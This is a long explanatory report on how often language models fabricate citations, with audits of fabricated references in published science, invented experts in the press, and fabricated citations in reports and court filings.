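*OpenBioRQ* reports even less fabrication by three open-weight models that had ten biomedical search tools. Only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers, or 0.7 percent, led to no record. An earlier count was more than ten times as high because the program treated requests that databases temporarily rejected as missing records. At least a tenth of the real citations pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. One answer gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. About 15 percent of the identifiers from one of the models, GLM-5.1, did not exist. Most of these were clinical-trial numbers that it had written from memory despite having the tools.

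Links to web pages are less reliable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses that ten search-enabled systems cited were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. This suggests that they never existed, although the archive misses some real pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 13.3 percent, in "deep research" mode, in which a system runs many searches and writes a long report. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5 percent, so long reports don't necessarily contain many invented links.

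Models still rely on memory when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models fabricated 1.8 percent of the fields, but only 50.9 percent of the references were entirely correct. They got 92.7 percent of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 percent for little-cited ones and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they searched the web for nearly all of these recent papers. Because the prompts named real papers, the test measures bibliographic errors and provides little evidence of how often models invent works.

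Other tests, some of ordinary chatbots, give a wide range of results:

- *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used the default version of the chatbot on questions from orthopedic guidelines. It fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1 percent, and got fewer than half of them entirely right.
- *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* puts fabrication in neurocritical care at 27 percent for a GPT model and 50 percent for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.
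- *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented citations from every chatbot except OpenEvidence, a specialist medical tool.
- *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found no invented references in five scored searches or in the reviews that Claude, NotebookLM and Codex wrote. It did find wrong titles, wrong page numbers and a quotation credited to an article when the words came from a referee's comment. A further search, which the researchers excluded from scoring, returned one nonexistent article with another paper's DOI.

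*GhostCite* is the main study whose findings conflict with the others. The 13 models it tested produced between 14 and 95 percent invalid citations, and online search made no consistent difference. The GLM-5.1 case suggests one possible explanation for the conflict, since search can prevent fabrication only if the model takes the reference from the search results.

A model can also have a low fabrication rate because it often declines to answer. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without search. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate per response but answered only about half the time. If a model fabricates in 5 percent of all responses but answers only half the requests, 10 percent of the references it gives are fabricated. Only two of the 26 models ever declined, so ranking the models by fabrication rate per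 response could produce a different order from ranking them by fabrication rate per reference.

### Why rare works are harder

GPT-4o did worse on the less-studied disorders, Naser's models did worse on recent papers, and Rao and Callison-Burch found the same slope with search switched on. The theorem of Kalai and Vempala, which ties the rate of falsehoods to the share of facts that appear only once in the corpus, suggests why rarity should matter. Take a corpus of one million documents with one arbitrary fact in each, and suppose that 200,000 of the facts appear only once. With a million possible falsehoods for every true fact, the formula given earlier becomes

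rate of false statements ≥ 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 19.3 percent

for a perfectly calibrated model. The result holds for any architecture. Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration alone cannot force a much higher rate than the share of facts seen once. Facts that the corpus repeats add nothing to the bound.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem mostly excludes references because they tend to be repeated in training data. The only exception they make is for very new publications that CVs and indexes haven't yet picked up. Naser's "recent" papers go back to 2020, so most should have been online long enough to be repeated. The gap between recent and seminal work therefore supports the general idea that models reproduce frequent items better, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. The theorem also describes a model writing without a prompt, whereas a request for eight papers can push a model towards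 works it barely retains. Kalai and Vempala also point out that post-training can lower the rate of falsehoods by making a model less calibrated.

Later work gives further reasons not to use the bound to predict a chatbot's error rate. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) considers treating the bound as an equation but keeps only the qualitative relationship, because the coefficients shifted so much with the model and the data.

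Fan and colleagues tested the effect of rarity more directly by asking models short questions about obscure works, including papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about works that they had made up. The models guessed more often about the obscure works than about the made-up ones, on which they were more likely to abstain. They suggest that an obscure work leaves just enough trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile, especially when tests reward guessing. Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for unsupported content: many web pages repeat a paper's title, but the details of its findings often appear only in the full text.

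### Neurons linked to wrong fields

Before looking inside a model for the source of the errors, Chen and colleagues had nine models write roughly 108,000 computer science references from memory and checked each field separately. Author lists were the least accurate field for every model. When Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the nine, wrote fifteen references at a time, it got 13 percent of author lists right, 39 percent of venues, 40 percent of titles and 41 percent of years. It got 54 percent of DOIs right, which is odd because DOIs are the hardest field to guess. The checking program looked up the DOI first, so it may have counted working DOIs as correct even when they belonged to other papers. Citation style made no measurable difference.

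They then trained a simple classifier for each field to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random wrong entry above a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own fields but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. In this model, at least, the signal for a wrong author list seems to differ from the signal for a wrong title.

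A neuron in such a model is a unit that outputs a number, its activation, at each token. Chen and colleagues measured how much each of 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output, and kept those that repeatedly predicted errors when they refitted the analysis on random halves of the data. This left 224 neurons for titles, 78 for authors and as few as 30 for DOIs. To test whether these neurons cause errors, they changed the neurons' activations while the model wrote new references. Quadrupling the activations of the title neurons cut title accuracy from 76.3 to 4.7 percent. Switching them off raised it to 82.8 percent, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5 to 23.7 percent. The same treatment slightly lowered accuracy for years and venues.

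The gains are too small to be conclusive. Each condition had only about 100 references, so the improvement in titles amounts to six or seven references. Switching off random neurons made the model worse, which suggests that the chosen ones are special, but the study did not test amplifying random neurons. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold also reduced author accuracy to zero, so the intervention may have damaged the model's recall in general. The study tested the intervention on only one model and one subject.

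### What people do with the output

Elicitation studies measure what a model offers, and people decide what to publish. Some authors never ask a model for references, and others look up every suggestion and delete those they cannot find. If *a* is the share of references that authors take from a model, *h* the share of those that are fabricated, and *s* the share of fabrications that survive the authors' and editors' checks, then roughly

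fabricated share of published references = a × h × s

An elicitation study estimates only *h*, and only for its own prompts. Suppose *a* is 20 percent and *h* is 5 percent. If nobody checks the references, 1 percent of published references will be fabricated. If people catch nine out of ten fabrications, the share falls to 0.1 percent with the same model.

We also can't work out how often models fabricate references from the share of published papers that contain one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found at least one hallucinated reference in 2.3 percent of the papers at SIGCSE TS 2026, a conference on computing education. That count could come from a few authors who pasted in a chatbot's list without reading it, or from many who checked the list and missed one.

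## Counts of fabricated references in published science

The two largest counts of fabricated references in published science each cover about 2.5 million papers but use different methods. Maxim Topaz and colleagues looked for individual references to works that do not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how much the share of references they could not find had risen since ChatGPT appeared.

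### Checking references one at a time

Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, published *Fabricated citations* with four colleagues as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They used the Open Access subset of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of full-text biomedical articles. The subset contained 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to February 2026, with 125.6 million references. According to HealthDay (2026), they kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each article it lists. That left 97.1 million references, or 77 percent.

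CIDRAP and other reports describe the steps that followed:

1. The researchers retrieved the record behind each identifier from PubMed and Crossref, the main registry of DOIs for journal articles, and compared it with the details in the reference.
2. They put mismatches through a series of filters, with the help of AI, to clear references that differed only in form, such as those with an abbreviated title.
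3. They searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
4. They counted a reference as fabricated if none of these databases contained it. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else, they recorded a reference error.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277. Many news reports cite a twelvefold rise, which is based on a different measure, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

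Most of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. In a 2025 article on surgical techniques for urinary diversion, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers could check were fabricated. All 18 fitted the article's narrow subject, listed real urologists as authors and were dated 2023 or 2024. The rate was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers.

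The system's positive predictive value of 91 percent comes from a check of 500 records. If that rate holds for the final list, about 360 of its 4,046 references are real. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers did not estimate recall (sensitivity), so the number of fabricated references the system missed is unknown. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, complained that the letter leaves out considerable detail about its methods. Her comments appear in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

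### Comparing with the years before ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from papers dated 2020 to 2025. Most came from three preprint repositories, where authors post papers before or without peer review. The rest came from a random tenth of the journal articles in PubMed Central's open collection.

*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes how Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for each reference. They discarded those without a title, 18.2 percent of the total, and looked up the rest by title in a combined index of two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Two titles matched if they were nearly identical or if one began or ended with the other. This step found 95.1 percent of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news stories, reports and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that the software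 had extracted badly, which left 1.54 percent unmatched.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar listed the work itself, listed a citation-only record with at least three citations, or showed the exact title in at least three places. A fabricated reference that has already spread to three papers can therefore pass as real. The researchers chose lenient rules so that their estimate would err on the low side, but this rule leaves the most widely spread fabricated references out of the count.

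Some real works always remain in the unmatched group because a database lacks them or the software garbled their titles. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues do not call any individual reference fabricated. They assume that this background of errors has stayed at its level of November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and count only the excess. In simplified form, their regression is

U = α + εₜ + γⱼ + error

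where *U* is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is not. The term εₜ is the change since November 2022 in the probability that a reference in month *t* is unmatched. The term γⱼ absorbs lasting differences between the journals and conferences that authors cite, so a shift towards obscure venues does not count as fabrication. Multiplying εₜ by the number of references in a month gives the estimated number of fabricated ones. For arXiv in August 2025, an excess of 0.39 percent among roughly 860,000 references comes to 3,353.

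| Repository | Main fields | Papers | Estimated fabrication rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 374,807 (sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December, which gave 146,932 fabricated references for the year. A projection like this cannot be precise to six digits. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the count must be scaled up from the one-tenth sample. SSRN has by far the highest rate, at 1.91 percent, but the smallest base. Its 767 fabricated references in August imply only about 40,000 usable references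 that month.

### What passes moderation and peer review

arXiv's moderators screen submissions, but they do not review them as a journal would. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected since January 2022. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8 percent of all fabricated references passed moderation, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects. Moderators often look no further than the title and abstract, so this figure does not show how many fabricated references they could catch if they checked for them.

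To test peer review, the researchers started with 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. Journals or conferences had published 3,992 of these by December 2025, and 2,241 were available in PubMed Central's open collection. An estimated 85.3 percent of the fabricated references in those preprints were still in the published version, so authors, reviewers and editors seldom removed them. Because the sample contains only accepted papers, it cannot show how many papers with fabricated references journals rejected. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 23 of 30 reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, which may be one reason fabricated ones remain.

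Fabrication rates were clearly lowest in the top tenth of biomedical journals by citation impact and highest in the bottom tenth, but among the journals in between they varied from 0.11 to 0.24 percent with no consistent trend.

After publication, a fabricated reference can enter the databases that people use to check references. Zhao and colleagues tracked works that Google Scholar listed only because other papers cited them, and found that their share of all references rose steeply from 2024 in all four repositories. A fabricated reference could be counted even if only one paper cited it. The growth therefore shows that search tools contain a growing number of entries with no underlying document, but not that later authors have copied those entries.

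### Why the two counts are so far apart

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references, 0.004 percent of those they checked, or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27 percent, or one in 370, which is about 65 times as high, although both teams drew on the same collection of articles.

The two estimates differ partly because Topaz and colleagues averaged over three years in which the rate rose sharply. By the end of 2025 they were finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so 0.013 percent of the checked references were fabricated, which is still a twentieth of the other estimate.

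The 23 percent of references that Topaz and colleagues excluded could account for most of the rest. PubMed gives identifiers only to works that it lists, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's identifier. A commenter on the Retraction Watch story suspects that publishers' software attaches most identifiers by automatic matching, and occasionally gives a fabricated reference the identifier of a similar real article. If that is right, the audit caught mainly the fabricated references that the software had wrongly matched to real articles, and left out those for which it found no match.

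For the overall rate to reach 0.27 percent, about 1.1 percent of the excluded references, those without identifiers, would have to be fabricated. This is plausible because most invented works would end up in that group, but Topaz and colleagues did not check it. It is also not entirely clear which references they excluded. Badalova and Mayr (2026) write in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that a DOI was enough for inclusion, whereas HealthDay and Practical Neurology mention only PubMed identifiers.

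The exclusion also helps to explain the audit's high precision. If only about 360 of the flagged references are real, the system wrongly flagged about one real reference in 270,000. Few automated checks have an error rate that low. Requiring an identifier removes most of the books, theses, reports and regional journals that exist but are hard to find. This makes the flags more reliable, but it also means the audit misses an unknown and probably large number of fabricated references.

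The remaining difference may lie in the higher estimate, which counts every unexplained increase in unmatched references as fabrication.

### Smaller audits

Other researchers have checked narrower collections, usually with a final check by hand. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) describes an audit of open-access publications by researchers at Dutch universities. The team accepted any reference with an existing DOI, even if the DOI might belong to another work, and searched for the remaining titles in four databases. It then let a language model with web search mark references as real, but not as fabricated. The team checked by hand only those articles that still had at least two missing references, so its count omits articles with a single fabricated one. Nearly three-quarters of the affected articles appeared in journals that independent committees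 in Norway recognise as scholarly.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined three major language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They mainly checked references to papers from these conferences or from arXiv, to keep the work manageable. They found 20 papers with fabricated references in 2024 and 275 in 2025, more than half of them at EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. *GhostCite* covers eight conferences on AI and computer security, and *Testing Our Foundations* covers computing education. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) audited four leading conferences with a program that sends unresolved references to a second, web-based check.

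| Audit | Papers examined | Checked by hand | Confirmed | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch universities (Veerbeek) | 136,471 | References in articles with two or more missing | Fewer than 1 in 10 (748 references in 208 articles) | 1 in 550 overall, 1 in 200 most recently |
| Language-processing conferences (Sakai and colleagues) | 17,842 | 2,950 papers | 295 papers (10%) | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
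| AI and security conferences (*GhostCite*) | 56,381 | 2,530 references | 739 references (29%), including 136 with wrong details | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Computing education (*Testing Our Foundations*) | 5,225 | 464 references | 30 references (6%) | None before 2025, 14 papers since |
| Four leading conferences (Russinovich and colleagues) | Accepted papers | Second check by web search | Under 1% of references in most cases | About 1 in 20 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025, with two or more each |

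The last column can't be used to rank the fields, because the teams counted different things. Russinovich and colleagues count references to real works if the author list is substantially wrong. *GhostCite* compares only titles, and its "ghost citations" are sources that a thorough search failed to find. Of the 30 references in *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 combine a real title with false authors or other false details, and many of these would lead a reader to a real paper. Zhao and colleagues' title search would have passed all 17.

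Even so, definitions may not explain all of the disagreement about USENIX Security, a computer security conference. *GhostCite* confirmed invalid references in only 11 of the conference's papers over six years. The rate of one in twenty reported by Russinovich and colleagues would mean about 22 of the 438 papers from 2025 alone, each with at least two such references. Some of the gap may be false alarms, since their program flagged 36 of 71 real references in a small test by Badalova and Mayr.

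### When the checking program causes the error

Automated counts of fabricated references can be badly wrong. İlter's audit of 50 survey papers on language models first gave an apparent fabrication rate of 17.0 percent. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with others in his paper, he repeated the work from the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check, or 0.14 percent.

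İlter traced the 939 citations that the first program had flagged as "phantom" and found that none was a fabricated reference. Of these, 208 corresponded to no reference and were probably fragments of tables and captions, while 652 led to the cited work once he read them correctly. The program missed all 13 fabricated references (a sensitivity of zero), nine of which were in 16 papers from which it had extracted nothing.

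Automatic classification was unreliable even with clean reference lists. The second program labelled 49 references as not found or as having another work's identifier, but only five were fabricated. The other eight fabricated references were so similar to real works that the program labelled them partial matches. İlter found them only by reviewing 326 doubtful entries with help from an AI assistant.

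Nine of the 13 are chimeric. One attributes a 2024 conference paper on ContrastiveMix, supposedly a method for understanding mixed-language speech, to Lin, Chen and Liu. ContrastiveMix is real, but Do, Lee and Hwang introduced it in a paper on searching across languages. Another cites "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" in the journal *Patterns*. The nearest real article has a different title and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the reference lists two of its authors, Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen, as Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen. One of the four references that İlter could not trace to any real work names "The AI Guy" as an author.

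Two of the chimeric references give the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distort. One cites Self-Refine, a method by which a language model improves its own output, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. Since the identifier leads to the real paper, these two could also count as severe bibliographic errors.

The teams that checked references by hand had similar trouble. Veerbeek reports that fewer than one in ten of the references the team examined were fabricated. The others included publications from before the internet, translated titles, conference papers that no index listed separately, forthcoming articles and book chapters behind paywalls. The team excluded references in which only the title was wrong, after several authors traced the fault to technical problems such as errors in their reference software.

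A single reference that can't be found is weak evidence of fabrication, but several in one paper are much stronger evidence. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabricated reference in only 5 percent of papers with one suspicious entry, but in 61 percent of papers with four and in all ten papers with nine or more. Software that occasionally garbles a title will rarely garble four in one bibliography, whereas an author who pastes in a chatbot's list may well copy several fabricated references at once.

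### How far a comparison over time solves the problem

If İlter had run his first program on surveys from 2021, it would probably have flagged a similar share of their citations, and the difference between the two periods would have been close to zero. Zhao and colleagues' comparison likewise subtracts a baseline, which removes any error that stays constant but not errors that grew while chatbots were spreading.

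Indexing delays could cause one such error, because databases have had only months to add the newest works cited in papers from August 2025, but years to add those cited in papers from 2021. Suppose 5 percent of the references in recent papers were to works only a few months old, and the databases lacked 5 percent of those works. The unmatched share would rise by 0.25 percentage points without any fabrication, which is nearly the whole estimate for PubMed Central. Authors may also cite more theses, technical reports and foreign-language journals than they did in 2021. The search of Google Scholar and the adjustment for venues reduce these errors but cannot rule them out.

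The rise appears in all four repositories, although the references came from authors' source files, PDFs, publishers' structured text and Crossref's records. A fault in one extraction method, like İlter's, could not have produced that pattern. Zhao and colleagues also had eight students search the web, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each repository, all from the third quarter of 2025. The share they judged nonexistent agreed with the regression's estimate in every repository. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so this check could have missed a moderate error, but not one as large as İlter's.

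The check's reliability depends on how strictly the students judged. They had to decide whether each cited paper existed, and a failed web search does not prove that it doesn't. The Dutch team also looked up volume and page numbers, and counted a reference as fabricated only if these did not lead to the work. It counted fewer than one in ten of its candidates as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues attribute a much larger share of their unmatched references to fabrication. Some of this difference must come from timing, since the Dutch candidates go back to 2023, when fabrication was rarer.

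The estimate for PubMed Central may also be too high, judging by the rate per paper it implies. With about 51 references in each paper, a rate of 0.27 percent means roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers. If the affected papers had three or four each, as in the Dutch study, about 4 percent of papers would contain at least one. The latest Dutch figure is 0.5 percent, which excludes articles with a single fabricated reference. Including them might double or triple that figure, and Dutch universities may not be typical of biomedical research worldwide, but the PubMed Central estimate would probably still be higher.

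The evidence for an increase is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The share of affected papers rose in 2025 in all four audits that included a final check by hand. The count of 4,046 fabricated references probably covers only a small, easily checked part of the problem, while 146,932 is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Even if the higher figure is correct, more than 99 percent of references in biomedical journals are genuine.

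### Language models or paper mills

Neither large study shows who or what produced any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, intentional misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce fake research articles and sell them to people who need publications. In one surgical journal, the same two authors were at the centre of 11 papers from 2025 with 15 fabricated references, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a paper mill.

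Some fabricated references are older than chatbots. *GhostCite* found that between 0.76 and 0.98 percent of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024. For example, a 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from the proceedings of a 2021 conference, but the researchers checked those proceedings and found no such paper. Language models can explain the rise to 1.61 percent in 2025 but not the earlier rate.

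In both large studies, the steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submission. But arXiv has no such delay, and the rate there also began its steepest climb in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that authors began to take more references from models once AI search and research assistants became available. This explanation fits the dates, but they did not test it.

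Better evidence comes from comparing papers written at the same time. Zhao and colleagues used an AI-text detector to score a tenth of arXiv's abstracts. Subfields with more machine-written text had more fabricated references. The correlation was 0.44, which means that differences in AI use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. A second detection method gave 0.36. Individual papers with more machine-written text also had more fabricated references. Detectors make mistakes, and authors in a hurry may both use AI and neglect their references, so the correlation does not prove that the models wrote the fabricated references. But the correlation is hard to explain if AI had nothing to do with the increase.

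On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. This is what one would expect if many ordinary authors accepted a few suggested references without checking them. Paper mills alone are unlikely to have caused the rise on arXiv and SSRN, because they sell publications that advance careers, and a preprint does less for a career than a journal article.

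The names in the unmatched references are also consistent with machine fabrication. After adjusting for ordinary errors, Zhao and colleagues found that identifiable researchers named in these references had on average 69 percent more publications than those named in comparable real references. A model that generates references without looking them up would probably favour names that appear often in its training text. A human forger might also choose famous names, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between papers.

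*Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) describes paper mills that use AI tools to produce papers at scale, so a fabricated reference could come from both a mill and a language model. Language models are the most likely main cause of the increase since 2024, but the evidence does not show how much of that increase came from paper mills.

### Few papers have been corrected

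When Topaz and colleagues completed their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, Topaz told ThePrint (2026). About 45 of the 2,810 papers had a correction, retraction or other notice. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and many publishers may not have known about the problem, but others had been in print since 2023 or 2024.

Editors and researchers disagree about the right response. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that a paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted. Topaz told Retraction Watch that he would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated references, and would correct those with one or two incidental ones. By his standard, most of the affected papers would need only a correction, since 91 percent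 contain no more than two fabricated references.

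## Invented experts and studies in news, reports and web pages

An editor who doubts a reference in a medical article can look it up in PubMed, but there is no such index of the people newspapers quote. An invented expert is usually discovered only when a reader becomes suspicious or the supposed employer sees the article. The evidence outside science is therefore mostly individual cases, along with a few audits that measured something related.

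### Experts their employers had never heard of

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an American digital-rights group whose staff often comment in the press. In June 2026, EFF complained that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five people as EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF has no such staff. It tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. The site then published a story quoting an invented EFF executive director, "Jared Cohen". EFF could not find out who or what had invented the six.

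In an earlier case, in 2025, EFF found that the technology site WinBuzzer had attributed a quotation to EFF staff member Corynne McSherry and linked to an article she never wrote. The journalist, who also runs the site, used the quotation again in two later stories. He replied to EFF, apologised and said that he used AI tools for research and citations, and that nonexistent quotes from EFF in particular kept turning up. EFF also found that the *Arabian Post* had described a "privacy advocate Linh Nguyen" as a member of EFF's staff. Nobody at EFF remembered her, a search of the field found no one by that name, and the article disappeared after EFF contacted an editor. EFF mentions no other outlet that cited these people or repeated the quotations.

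A newspaper supplement called "Heat Index" reached far more readers. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* both ran it in May 2025, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* (2025). Its reading list recommended made-up novels credited to well-known authors, such as "Tidewater Dreams" by Isabel Allende. The freelance writer admitted asking a chatbot for the list and not checking it, though he could not remember whether he had used ChatGPT or Claude. King Features, which syndicated the supplement, said it had fired him (Fortune, 2025).

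The supplement's experts were harder to rule out than its books. Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025) cites a search of the University of Colorado's website for one of them, Jennifer Campos, that found only a graduating student of that name who works in advertising. PEN America repeats the *Guardian*'s finding that Cornell University's staff directory does not list Catherine Furst, a supposed food anthropologist there. Neither check is a denial by the university, so strictly both women are untraceable rather than proven inventions, although the writer's admission leaves little doubt that they were invented. The supplement also quoted Brianna Madia, a real author, from a 2023 interview with *Outside* magazine that nobody can find, so the quotation looks invented.

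404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* established that both newspapers ran a supplement from King Features, which belongs to the publisher Hearst. They did not copy from each other, so a count of how far an invented expert has spread should treat such syndicated copies as one text.

When the quoted person is real, they can say whether the words are genuine. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Peter Vandermeersch, a senior figure at the European newspaper group Mediahuis, attributed made-up quotations to eight commentators, including the writer of the Review's article. A reporter then checked his newsletter and found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts, or 28 percent. This is a true rate, but it covers only one author, whose work was already under suspicion.

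Sometimes the journalist is invented too. *Wired*, *Business Insider* and the San Francisco site SFGate removed stories by "Margaux Blanchard", who was probably not a real person. The Mill, a Manchester news site, notes that her *Wired* feature quoted people who had left no trace online.

### Personas invented by marketers

A model that writes a news story may invent a professor because such stories usually quote one. Many of the fake experts in the British press come instead from marketers who want links to a company's site. Search engines rank a site higher when reputable sites link to it, and a newspaper that quotes a company's expert often includes such a link. Some marketers therefore create a person with a name, a job and perhaps an AI-generated portrait, and have a language model write the expert's advice. The model has not made a mistake about its sources, so teaching models to be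 honest about sources would do little to stop the practice.

In *Named*, an investigation for the trade publication *Press Gazette*, Waugh (2026) listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had appeared over 1,000 times in British newspapers, magazines and websites. One was a supposed psychiatrist attached to an online sex-toy shop. More than 20 were attached to three related companies that help people find tradespeople. Waugh found no LinkedIn or social media profiles for these 20-plus experts and, more tellingly, no way for a customer to hire them.

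An absence of this kind is weaker evidence than a denial, but occasionally the company admits that the person is invented. For *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) asked the firm Global Work and Travel about its prolific travel writer Jessie Chambers, and it replied that she was "an editorial byline and representative voice" for its staff. Suspicion can also be misplaced. *Press Gazette* removed another expert from its list after her company said it had not supplied the photograph that contributed to the doubts about her.

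These personas appeared in many outlets mostly because marketers email one press release to dozens of newsrooms, and several print it. A thousand appearances may therefore involve very little copying between newspapers. There seem to be many such personas. The co-founder of Pressflow, a service that puts journalists in touch with experts, told Waugh that during one surge she had rejected 25 of 37 sign-ups because she doubted they were authentic.

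### Reports and court filings

Evidence on government and consultancy reports comes from individual cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common fabricated citations are. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the more than 500 studies cited in a White House report on children's health did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist listed as first author of one, said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting errors, although some of the links contained a marker that ChatGPT leaves in its citations. Later that year, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report on the welfare system. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o.

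There is a running count of fabricated citations in court filings, because courts publish their decisions and opposing lawyers have every reason to look up a precedent. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the legal scholar Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. His quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, which is on pace for about 200. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models, but he is still adding cases, so the figures for recent quarters may rise. His *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only cases in which a court decision dealt with the hallucinated material, so it misses invented precedents that nobody noticed. For England and Wales, Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism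 count of at least 25 cases in 2026, which also includes machine-written witness statements. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 cases across the United Kingdom by October, but some of those are only suspected.

### Audits of chatbots and Wikipedia

All these counts include only problems that someone noticed. Auditors avoid this limitation by choosing their material in advance. Two large audits have examined how machine-written text uses sources outside science.

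For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC, put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists assessed the answers. According to the EBU, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, and 20 percent of answers had major accuracy problems, including made-up details.

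The sourcing figure depends heavily on one product. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, Gemini's rate is 72 percent and each of the other assistants' is below 25 percent. If all four assistants supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17 percent. The assistants were also improving. Between two rounds of the BBC's own questions in 2025, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

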